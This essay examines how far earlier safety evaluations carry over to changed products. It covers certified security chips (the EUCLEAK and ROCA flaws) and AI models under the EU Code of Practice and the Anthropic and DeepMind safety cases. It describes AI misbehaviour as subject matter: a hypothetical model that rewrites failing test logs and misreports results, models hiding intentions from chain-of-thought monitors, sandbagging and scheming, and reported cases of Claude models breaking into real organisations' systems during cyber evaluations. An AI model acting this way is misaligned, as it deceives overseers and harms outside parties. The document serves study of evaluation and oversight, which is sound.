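Regression test selection means choosing which old tests to repeat after a program changes. Suppose a program has 1,000 tests, and the developers have recorded which parts of the code each one runs. If they change a function that only 120 of the tests use, they repeat those 120 and keep the results of the other 880. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), by Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold, describes an algorithm that selects tests by comparing the structure of the old and new programs. They called a method "safe" if, under certain conditions, it never leaves out an existing test that could reveal a fault in the modified program. One condition is that nothing except the code changes.

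If nobody has changed the code, such a method selects no tests. For Ariane's alignment software, it would have been correct not to repeat the old tests, because they would have given the same results. The FAA's impact analysis is broader because it also covers changes to hardware and the operating environment. A new trajectory should therefore prompt engineers to write new tests, which cannot be obtained by selecting from the existing ones.

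The same limit applies to a newly identified defect, including a flaw in a certified chip that nobody has altered. If none of the 1,000 tests can reveal the defect, repeating all of them is no more useful than repeating 120. Developers need to write a test that can reveal it and run that test on the versions already in use as well as the new one.

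## Certified security chips and the flaws their evaluations missed

Passports, bank cards and login keys contain chips designed to hide a secret key even from someone who has stolen the device. Before selling such a chip, the maker usually pays a specialist laboratory to attack it. In 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roche extracted the key from a certified chip after a few minutes of measurements. The flaw he used had existed for about 14 years, and about 80 evaluations had missed it. These chips were doing the job that the laboratories had tested, unlike Ariane's software, which failed because engineers moved it to a new rocket.

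### How Common Criteria certification works

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products. The maker writes a security target, which describes the product and lists its security requirements. Many makers start from a protection profile, a template for one type of product, such as a smart card. An accredited laboratory tests the product against the security target, and a national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), issues the certificate. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of more than 5,000 certificates, reports that the process can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

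The Common Criteria standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5). At higher levels, the laboratory must assume a more capable attacker. Many chips for identity and bank cards are evaluated at level 5. The laboratory can read the source code, which outside researchers usually cannot.

There is some evidence that stricter evaluation helps. Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products with a US database of known vulnerabilities. Products certified at higher AVA_VAN levels had less severe vulnerabilities (a rank correlation of −0.34), though hardly fewer of them (−0.08). The comparison left out smart cards, because their makers rarely report flaws to that database, so it is only indirect evidence about chips.

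A finished card combines a chip, a library of cryptographic functions, an operating system and applications, often from different companies. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory testing the card accepts the results for the certified chip and concentrates on what the card's maker added. The chip's laboratory writes a confidential report for this purpose. This sensibly avoids repeating expensive work, but the card inherits any flaw that the chip's laboratory missed.

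A card's maker can also misuse a sound component. Researchers who found a timing leak called Minerva in a certified smart card traced it to a certified library inside the card. The library had secure functions and fast ones, and according to its security target, the fast ones had no protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The researchers thought the card probably used the fast functions by mistake. If so, the library's certificate was accurate but did not cover how the card used it.

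### EUCLEAK: a calculation that takes varying time

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes the attack on Infineon's chips. Roche's main target was the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in to websites. The website sends the device a challenge, and the chip inside signs it with a secret key. Infineon made both the chip and the library that computes the signature.

For each signature, the chip picks a new random number k and calculates:

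$$s=k^{-1}(h+rd) \bmod N$$

Here d is the secret key, h is a digest of the message, r is a number derived from k, and N is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the key:

$$d=r^{-1}(ks-h) \bmod N$$

The chip therefore has to protect k as carefully as the key. The weak step was the modular inversion, which finds k⁻¹, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when you multiply it by k and divide by N. Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions. The number of divisions and the time each one takes depend on the input. A working chip gives off a faint electromagnetic signal, so an attacker with a probe just above it can time the steps and work out the input.

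As a countermeasure, Infineon's library multiplied k by a random 32-bit number before the inversion, so the timings revealed only the product. But there are about 4.3 billion such multipliers, few enough for a computer to try them all. Infineon told Roche that it had fixed the flaw by making the multiplier as long as the other numbers in the calculation, which are 256 bits long in a YubiKey.

An attacker needs the device for long enough to open it and take a few minutes of measurements. Roche put the cost of a basic setup at about €10,000. He used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but thought a cheaper one would have been enough. He then took about 24 hours to work out the key, and expected better software to cut that to less than an hour. If the website also asks for a password, the attacker has to steal that too. The attacker must also repair the case before returning the device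 so that the owner doesn't notice.

Roche carried out the full attack on a YubiKey 5Ci and an older smart card from Feitian. Yubico, the YubiKey's maker, confirmed that the whole YubiKey 5 series was vulnerable. It fixed new devices with firmware 5.7 by switching to its own library, but owners can't update the firmware on older ones. Roche also found strong signs of the flaw in two other Infineon products, one of them a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that helps computers start up securely. He suspected that every Infineon security chip using the company's library was vulnerable, and Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this.

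Passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars may use the same library, but Roche did not test any of them. Some large card makers write their own libraries and so avoid the flaw. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI said in September 2024 that the German identity card was not vulnerable.

### Why 80 evaluations were not 80 independent chances

Roche's chart of Infineon's certifications shows 77 reports on 19 chip models. Some were below the highest level, since laboratories evaluated the TPMs at level 4. Even so, if each of 80 evaluations had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all would miss it would be only about 0.02%.

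The evaluations were not independent, however. Suppose there is a 10% chance (b) that the evaluators share a blind spot, so that none of them can find the flaw. Otherwise, each evaluation has its own 10% chance (s) of finding it. The chance that n evaluations all miss an existing flaw is then:

$$P(\text{all miss})=b+(1-b)(1-s)^n$$

| Number of evaluations | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
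|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% |
| 10 | 35% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 21% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 11% |
| 80 | 0.02% | 10% |

If the evaluators may share a blind spot, 80 clean evaluations provide about as much evidence as one inspection with a probability of detection of 0.9, and the last 40 add almost nothing. On these assumptions, if someone later finds a flaw that all 80 evaluations missed, there is a 99.8% chance that the evaluators shared a blind spot. The 10% figures are only illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who runs successive AI models through one set of tests.

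The code was the most obvious thing these evaluations had in common. Roche had good reason to think Infineon had kept the same inversion method throughout. Many of the evaluations also covered chips that laboratories had tested before. BSI certified one pair of related chips seven times between 2015 and 2024.

The evaluators probably also shared the assumption that an algorithm with no known attack was safe. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that considered this form of the Euclidean algorithm safe because its authors knew of no published attack on it. An evaluator who noticed the varying running time could have reasoned the same way, and added that the random multiplier would hide k anyway. Roche saw the variation by early 2022, but his first attack failed in 2023 and he abandoned the project that summer. He resumed it in early 2024 and succeeded in March. The laboratories' equipment might therefore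 have recorded the leak without anyone recognising it as dangerous, as happened with the warm spots on the fan blades. Outsiders cannot check, because the laboratories keep their results confidential.

By 2020 this assumption was harder to defend, because Minerva and another attack, TPM-Fail, had exploited timing leaks in the same kind of signature on other companies' certified chips. These attacks gave evaluators good reason to question any operation on k that took a variable amount of time. Evaluators could also read the algorithm in the source code, while Roche had to reconstruct it from electromagnetic signals.

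Janovsky and colleagues point to two further problems. The same laboratory usually carries out later evaluations of a product, partly because the earlier work is confidential. The maker also pays for the evaluations, which gives the laboratory an incentive to pass products that should fail. But evaluators could have missed EUCLEAK without that incentive, since researchers whom Infineon was not paying missed it too.

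Repeat evaluations sometimes turn up new problems. In 2023, the laboratory evaluating one Infineon chip family ran improved penetration tests, which led to new restrictions on how customers should use the chips (sec-certs, *Infineon Security Controller IFX_CCI_00000Fh*, 2025). But Roche later listed the same family among those with a vulnerable signature library. An evaluator could have caught the vulnerability by requiring every operation on a secret to take constant time, whether or not anyone had shown how to exploit variations in timing.

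After Roche published the attack, others could repeat it much faster. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks with equipment built in its own laboratory. Publication made any laboratory that looked for the flaw more likely to find it, but it also made the attack easier for criminals.

### ROCA and the certificates that rest on one another

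In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's software for generating RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and it is safe to publish only if nobody can work out the primes. Infineon's software generated primes with a pattern that made them much easier to recover. An attacker could do this from the public key alone, without access to the chip.

The pattern also let owners re-test their devices easily, because anyone could check a public key for it. EUCLEAK leaves no such pattern in a key, so owners have to find out which library their device contains or measure the chip.

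The M7892 B11 chip had both the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws, which were in different parts of Infineon's cryptographic software. BSI certified the chip five times between 2012 and 2020, so at least one evaluation came after ROCA was disclosed and still missed EUCLEAK.

Authorities also had trouble tracing which products contained the ROCA flaw. In June 2017, an Austrian provider sent EU members a memo naming two vulnerable smart-card platforms. The memo named the company that had assembled the platforms but not Infineon. Estonia had issued identity cards with a vulnerable chip, but its government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

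Janovsky and colleagues tested whether Estonia could have learned of the flaw from the certificates. They built a tool, also called sec-certs, that maps which certificates refer to one another. Starting from the two platforms in the memo, they found the certificates for the chips inside and more than a hundred others that referred to those chips. The Estonian card was not among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same library. To find it, they had to start again from every chip that contained that version of the library. An automatic search of the links therefore still required an expert who understood that the library was the common factor.

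Searching the official Common Criteria website for the library's name gave three certificates, and searching for its version number gave 32. The sec-certs tool linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16. The results show which products to check, but some may not be vulnerable, because a certificate may mention another for an unrelated reason, and a card that contains the chip may not use its RSA functions. The tool will also miss products whose paperwork does not name the component.

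The public vulnerability database's entry for ROCA at first mentioned only TPMs, although most of Infineon's smart cards were vulnerable too. Janovsky and colleagues want makers to define a product's boundaries more clearly and to link each certificate to standard product identifiers, so that a search for a flawed library would find every product that contains it.

### Changed products and new attacks

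A Common Criteria certificate covers one fixed configuration, so makers use a set of procedures called assurance continuity to carry its results forward. Under the EUCC, the European Union's version of the system, these procedures include both reviewing changed products and reassessing unchanged ones. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) sets out what should happen in each case.

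| Situation | Procedure | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor change that does not harm the certified assurance | Maintenance | Stays valid without a new evaluation of the security functions |
| Major change that may harm it | Re-evaluation | Old results no longer suffice |
| Same product, but attackers have improved | Reassessment | Certification body confirms or extends it, or withdraws it and perhaps issues one with a different scope |

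The Commission gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. This is a reasonable precaution, because a fix can introduce new faults. But until the re-evaluation is finished, owners must either install the fix and use an uncertified version or keep using one known to be vulnerable. The EUCC partly deals with this by letting evaluators assess in advance a maker's process for issuing patches.

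Infineon's TPMs were re-evaluated fairly quickly. The company told Roche on 26 July 2024 that it had a working fix, and BSI issued three new TPM certificates between 2 and 14 October. BSI told heise online that the software updates had fixed EUCLEAK. But BSI (2024) describes the software covered by the first of these certificates only as including "optimizations and bugfixes", so a buyer who read only that entry would not learn that earlier versions had a serious flaw.

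The status of other chips is less clear. In a talk also titled *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) listed nine chip certificates issued after the disclosure and labelled each with the vulnerable library, but the labels do not show whether the certificates covered it. The title of a December 2024 BSI certificate for one of those chips lists three optional software components, and none is an elliptic-curve library, the kind that contained the flaw. Leaving the library out would make the certificate accurate, but it would not help people whose devices already contained the old version. Roche knew of no new version of the library for the oldest chip family, which includes the YubiKey's chip.

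Makers have also used maintenance to avoid dealing with vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 maintenance updates for products other than smart cards, all with vulnerabilities disclosed after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. In several cases, makers argued that a flaw lay outside the certified part of the product, but their reasons were in a confidential report.

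### Should a certificate lapse when a new attack appears?

The argument for letting a certificate lapse is that buyers rely on it as a statement about the product's current security. The reissued TPM certificates run for five years, and researchers can publish a new attack at any time in that period. The EUCC partly reflects this reasoning, since a product that fails reassessment should lose its certificate, but someone has to start the reassessment. A maker whose chips cannot be updated has little reason to request a test that the chips will probably fail, so certification bodies need to start reassessments without waiting for a request.

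The case against letting certificates lapse automatically is that a new attack may matter little for a particular use. NinjaLab, Roche's company, advised people to keep using vulnerable YubiKeys because they still protect against phishing, which is much more common than someone opening the device in a laboratory. If certificates lapsed on the day an attack was published, organisations that require certified products might have to stop using the affected ones before replacements were available. A lapse would also remove certification from functions that the attack did not affect.

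Withdrawing credit only for the broken function makes more sense, as the FAA does when it judges reused software objective by objective. For EUCLEAK, the certification body would suspend the claim about signatures as soon as it confirmed the attack, but keep the claims about encryption until someone had reason to doubt them. It could then reassess the product for each use, since an attack that requires physical access to the device threatens a passport more than a chip in a locked server room.

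Whichever rule applies, owners need to know why a certificate has ended. Janovsky and colleagues, again excluding smart cards, found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year. Only two of those products had a publicly known vulnerability, so the researchers inferred that makers usually end certificates early for other reasons. Those reasons are missing from the records, and the researchers want certification bodies to publish them. BSI told heise online that makers who use certified components pass on information to their own customers. According to the German security consultancy Secorvo (2024), most makers of possibly affected products had still not said by November 2024 whether theirs were vulnerable.

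## Crediting one AI model's evaluations to the next

Infineon sold chips with the same flawed calculation for about 14 years, but developers of large AI models may replace a model within months and adjust it several times before that, so an evaluation can be out of date soon after it ends. Full evaluations are also slow. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic spent six months and gathered information from hundreds of people for a 60-page report on the risk of sabotage by one model, Claude Opus 4. By the time outside reviewers published their assessment of that report in October 2025, Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

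Developers would therefore like to credit one model's evaluations to the next through a similarity argument. Suppose every model starts with a 10% chance (p) of having some defect, and a test with a probability of detection of 0.8 finds nothing in model A. The chance that A has the defect falls to about 2.2%. Model B either shares A's condition, with probability r, or has its own 10% chance:

$$P(\text{B defective})=r\,P(\text{A defective})+(1-r)\,p$$

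The chance that B has the defect is about 3% if r is 0.9 and about 6% if r is 0.5. But if the test could not have detected the defect in A, the chance stays at 10%, however alike the models are. If somebody later finds the defect in A, the chance that B has it is 91% when r is 0.9. A developer who uses B's similarity to A to claim credit for A's good results therefore has to accept that a defect found in A counts against B.

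### The EU's rule for similar models

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out that chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It includes a rule for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model.

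The chapter covers the most advanced models, whose developers must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers apply the similarity rule to each risk separately, much as the FAA credits reused software one objective at a time. A new model can therefore qualify under the rule for the risk of cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

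The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must have passed a full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know the reference model well, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this knowledge when the developer made the reference model itself. Otherwise, the developer needs access to everything a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters, so it usually can't use a competitor's model. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

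To credit a reference model's evaluations to a new model, the developer first works out how the new model might cause harm, and must find no foreseeable scenario that differs materially from those for the reference model. The developer then runs lightweight benchmarks on which a higher score means more of a potentially dangerous capability. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard a small increase that does not materially raise the risk. No other known difference between the models, such as a difference in safeguards, may foreseeably raise the risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to account for missing information and uncertain measurements.

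A new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessor, so the rule is mainly useful for smaller models and modest updates. A model that qualifies brings its developer relief from four duties:

| Duty | Relief |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Waived for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived for the risk in question |
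| New report every six months for the most capable models | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the report | Waived |

The developer must still run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

The rule is weaker because it exempts models that were on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. These models can serve as references without a full assessment, so there may be very little evidence to apply to the next model.

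A developer might also compare model B with A, then C with B. Small declines in safety could then add up to a large one. The Code appears to prevent this because a reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the Code treats the waived duties as missing parts of that assessment. But it does not explicitly bar a model accepted on similarity from becoming a reference.

### When someone identifies a new risk

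Suppose a developer has accepted model B because it is similar to model A, and researchers then discover a risk that nobody considered when A was assessed. The Code has no separate clause for this situation, but its general provisions determine most of what should happen next.

The developer must update a model's report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks is "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues' examples include a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model", and any development suggesting that the old assessment was materially inaccurate. Their definition of a similar model explicitly covers both reference models and the models compared with them, so an incident with either A or B is a reason to look at the other again. To update the report, the developer must do a new full assessment, starting with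 identifying risks, but it can keep any earlier parts that are still appropriate.

A loses its status as a reference only if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. If a discovery shows only that the old tests could not detect the new failure, the developer must reassess A, but A may remain a reference in the meantime. In safety-case terms, such a discovery is an undercutting defeater, which is enough to reopen the report, but ending A's reference status requires something closer to a rebutting defeater.

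If the discovery reveals a new category of risk, A's earlier approval should give B no credit for it, because the rule applies to each risk separately and A's assessment includes no finding on this one. That reading does not help with the exempt models from before July 2025, which needed no such finding.

The two models may also have the new flaw to the same degree. The comparison is then still correct, because B is no more dangerous than A, but it is no longer a reason to think B is safe.

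Once A loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference for B or to carry out the duties it had skipped. Some models will have been replaced by then. During those six months, the developer must still respond to a known danger by updating B's report within a reasonable time, and it may keep B on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable. The delay mainly postpones outside scrutiny, which is strange just after the discovery of a defect that the developer's own tests missed.

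### What prompts a new evaluation

As signatories of the Code, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google must each write "trigger points" for lighter evaluations into their safety frameworks. They can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the tools a model can use. The Code doesn't set specific values, so two companies can comply with very different schedules. All three must also reassess after an incident.

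Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold as a buffer below each dangerous level of capability. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level either. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, citing the company's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

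The interval between tests of an AI model works like the inspection interval for a fan blade. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 and the alert threshold is 50. A model just under the threshold is about 20 points below the dangerous score, so if scores rise by at most 5 points a month, testing every four months is enough. If the rate doubles to 10 points a month, a successor could reach 70 after two months, halfway to the next test.

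In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeats a promise to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made the promise to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The company must still judge whether a model is more capable than Opus 4.5, but that is easier than judging whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

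A newly identified defect would not trigger a new test under DeepMind's threshold or Anthropic's promise. Discovering that a model has been hiding its mistakes does not make it more capable, and the next scheduled test may be months away. The Code's incident rule suits this situation better because it does not depend on a change in the model.

### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic (2025) described its report on Opus 4 as an early pilot. The company had already decided that the model was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so the release did not depend on the result. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed several drafts.

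According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It relied on three general claims:

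- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic also argued that its conclusion applied to future models within a stated scope. METR agreed, and accepted that Opus 4.1 fell within that scope.

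The public cannot fully check this extension. METR relied partly on redacted details about how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. It also used Anthropic's estimate of "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. METR could not verify that estimate directly. It thought Anthropic had good commercial reasons for the redactions, but they were the only redactions it considered material to its assessment.

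Some of the three claims are also easier to carry over to a later model than others. The first depends on a weakness that developers are trying to remove. METR even thought Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks if someone paid for an elaborate setup, such as running 1,000 attempts and taking a vote. For later models, it recommended finding ways to set upper bounds on capability when a model can already do tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. The claim about goals could still hold for a more capable model, but only if the training that shaped those goals stayed much the same.

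METR's most useful contribution came from asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information on how it had addressed this problem in Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

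So one outside question exposed a possible defect in the evidence for several models. METR still thought the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, but it maintained two related objections. A model might hide bad goals by habit, without ever reasoning about it in writing, and evaluation awareness might have distorted the alignment tests more than Anthropic allowed for. Both objections would matter more for a stronger successor, even one trained the same way.

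Anthropic continued to make claims about future models in its report on Opus 4.6. The first claim METR (2026) lists is that models the company trains soon by its usual methods will probably not have coherent goals that are both misaligned and dangerous. A second claim relies on tests of Opus 4.6 itself. Combining the two is sensible because the first relies on the training process and the second on checks of one model it produced. If someone finds a fault in the process, such as the pressure on written reasoning, the first claim becomes weaker for every model at once.

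### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The case Barrett and colleagues reviewed is about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm this way. DeepMind offered test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

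DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also pointed out that DeepMind was working to improve many of the abilities whose absence kept the model safe. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people believe all help a model scheme, but they also make it a better product, so the developer is deliberately lowering r in the earlier formula.

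The reviewers asked for explicit triggers for re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. They also wanted validity boundaries, stated conditions under which the case no longer holds. A boundary might specify the model version, where people may use it and the highest test score at which the argument still holds. A developer could then see that the case had expired without having to reargue it.

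New evidence can defeat this kind of case without any change to the model. The reviewers challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth by citing two accidents in which nobody at the company responsible needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

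These were accidents rather than schemes, so they do not refute DeepMind's argument, but they show that ordinary oversight can let through a single disastrous change. A scheming model might exploit the same weakness. If the reviewers are right, DeepMind's stealth results could be accurate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and all its successors without showing that the models are safe, so rerunning the stealth tests on each new model would not fix the argument.

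Some of the review is demanding for what may have been a research paper. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release, but they judged it as though DeepMind had. They are right that without controlled changes and repeat testing, evidence for one version gives "no guarantee" for the next, but results for a closely similar model can still be good evidence if the tests could detect the problem.

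### Keeping a safety case up to date

A developer who wants to reuse parts of a safety case needs to know which evidence supports which claim. Otherwise, they have to redo everything or guess what needs repair. Around 2000, Tim Kelly and John McDermid described a systematic method for maintaining safety cases using diagrams of the links between evidence and claims. When new information challenges one item, engineers follow the links upwards to every claim that depends on it and then decide what to repair.

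*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adapts this upkeep to AI models that change often. After each update, the developer argues again that the system "remains acceptably safe". The supporting evidence includes a controlled procedure for making and reversing changes, a comparison with the previous version, and measurements from live use that stay within preset limits. Every result has a date and a link to the version it came from.

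An update passes the paper's comparison if it shows no statistically significant decline on safety benchmarks. This can be a weak test. Suppose the old version fails 4 of 200 safety tests and the new one fails 8. The failure rate has doubled, but the difference is well short of statistical significance, so the update passes. The developer would need about 1,100 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 2% to 4%.

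It is better to decide beforehand how large an increase is tolerable and have the developer show that the true increase is smaller. With a limit of one percentage point, the same results would fail, because they are compatible with an increase of up to 4.8 points. The paper uses this approach elsewhere, in a trial where an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. The limit also needs scrutiny. The two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, so a limit of five points, which is one reading of the paper's limit, would have allowed a rate of up to 8%. The measured rate with the AI model was 2.8%.

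A dynamic safety case links claims to live measurements, so that developers can see from a bad reading that a claim may have failed. According to the paper, Cârlan and colleagues recently developed this idea for advanced AI. If the claim is that users report fewer than ten harmful answers a week, software can count the reports and raise an alarm at ten. These alarms are useful for known problems, but they cover only what somebody has chosen to measure. A developer must add a newly identified defect to the case by hand, and may need to invent a new measurement for it.

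Anthropic's later reports include some of this upkeep. One has a section on how the company's safeguards have changed since the previous report. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August 2026 edition as organised by type of risk, threat and relevant model. This layout lets the company state and correct a shared argument in one place, as long as readers can still tell which tests covered which model.

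### A small case after a new failure

Suppose a company uses model A to fix bugs in its software and wants to switch to model B. The company argues in its safety case that B is safe enough for this work because a person approves every change. The person relies on the model's summary of which tests the new code passed, and a monitoring program compares that summary with the test log.

Then an engineer notices that when a test fails, A sometimes changes the log entry to a pass and writes a matching summary. All the old checks relied on the log being correct.

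| Claim | Evidence | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can release a change without human approval | Audit of access controls | Survives |
| A reports test results truthfully | 2,000 summaries matched their logs | Falls |
| B is at least as truthful as A | B did equally well on the same 2,000 tasks | Survives as a comparison but no longer supports B's safety |
| The monitor catches false reports | It caught 95% of planted false summaries | Survives where the log is intact and falls where the model has edited it |
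| B is safe enough to fix bugs | The claims above | Unsupported until the company gets new evidence |

The access controls still work, but they offer less protection than the company thought, because a person may rely on a false log and approve bad code. The comparison between A and B is even less helpful, since both models could have edited their logs throughout the trial and still received perfect scores.

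The company can repair the case without repeating the audit of access controls. It can send the log to a place where the model can't change it, so that the monitor has a reliable record to compare with the summary. It then needs a new trial of the monitor and new runs of B on tasks designed to elicit edits to the log. If B makes no such edits in 300 runs, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1% on similar tasks.

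If the company knew only that A was a "safe reference model" and B was similar, it could not separate these claims and would have to keep or withdraw the approval as a whole.

### The case for reuse and the case against

The best reason to allow reuse is that developers often change a model to make it safer, and requiring a full evaluation after every change would give them a reason to delay small fixes or save them up for the next release. Owners of certified chips face a similar problem when a security patch means the certificate no longer covers their product.

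Reuse also saves the time of qualified evaluators, who are scarce. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and lets a developer go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched and found nobody qualified. Outside evaluators can find more by examining a model with new abilities than by repeating the same tests on a slightly cheaper version of an old one.

However, a developer who relies on a new model's similarity to an earlier one usually relies on the same tests too, and so misses whatever those tests miss. Infineon's 80 evaluations show how little repeating the same tests can achieve. Benchmark comparisons are also better at measuring what a model can do than what it tends to do. A new model might score lower on every test of dangerous skills yet be more willing to deceive its users. A low score can also be misleading if the model underperforms on purpose.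 The Code requires developers to look for other relevant differences, but developers may not know that these differences exist.

Reusing earlier evaluations is even harder for companies that build products on someone else's model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that the supplier may update the model without telling them. They cannot make a similarity argument for an update they don't know about.

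The waiver of external evaluation is the hardest part of the EU rule to defend. The developer makes the comparison itself, and a favourable result lets it avoid the outsiders who might question it. The reference model may never have had an external evaluation either, if it was already on the market in July 2025 or if its developer could not find an evaluator. Anthropic looked again at the pressure on its models' written reasoning only because METR asked. When a model is similar to an earlier one, a short outside review of the changes and the assumptions the two models share would take far less time than a full evaluation and might still catch such a mistake.

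## Anthropic's search of old evaluation transcripts in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched the transcripts of completed evaluations for a kind of failure that nobody had considered when designing them. An evaluation transcript is a record of what a model received, wrote and did during a test run. It can cover thousands of steps and includes the model's written reasoning, so it preserves far more than the French technicians' notes on "spurious" echoes. Anthropic found real break-ins that it had not noticed for months, then had to work out how many more there might be and why the models had broken in.

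### The first search and the incident it missed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar events and stopped all its cyber evaluations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It identified three incidents the next day and published them on 30 July.

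The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems. Claude attacked the same company in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were offline, but the environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, had an open internet connection. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application.

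The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation that METR was preparing, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. These runs also had internet access. In one, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The new assessment did not cover a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported in August.

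The January transcript was already in storage when METR reviewed Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6 in March. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would have been less confident without the model's weeks of public use with no major incidents. That record was accurate, since the break-in happened during an evaluation of an early version, but a reviewer who gives weight to such a record would want to know about the break-in.

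### What a two-stage search can miss

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are extra copies of a model that take on part of a task. Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which narrowed them to 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

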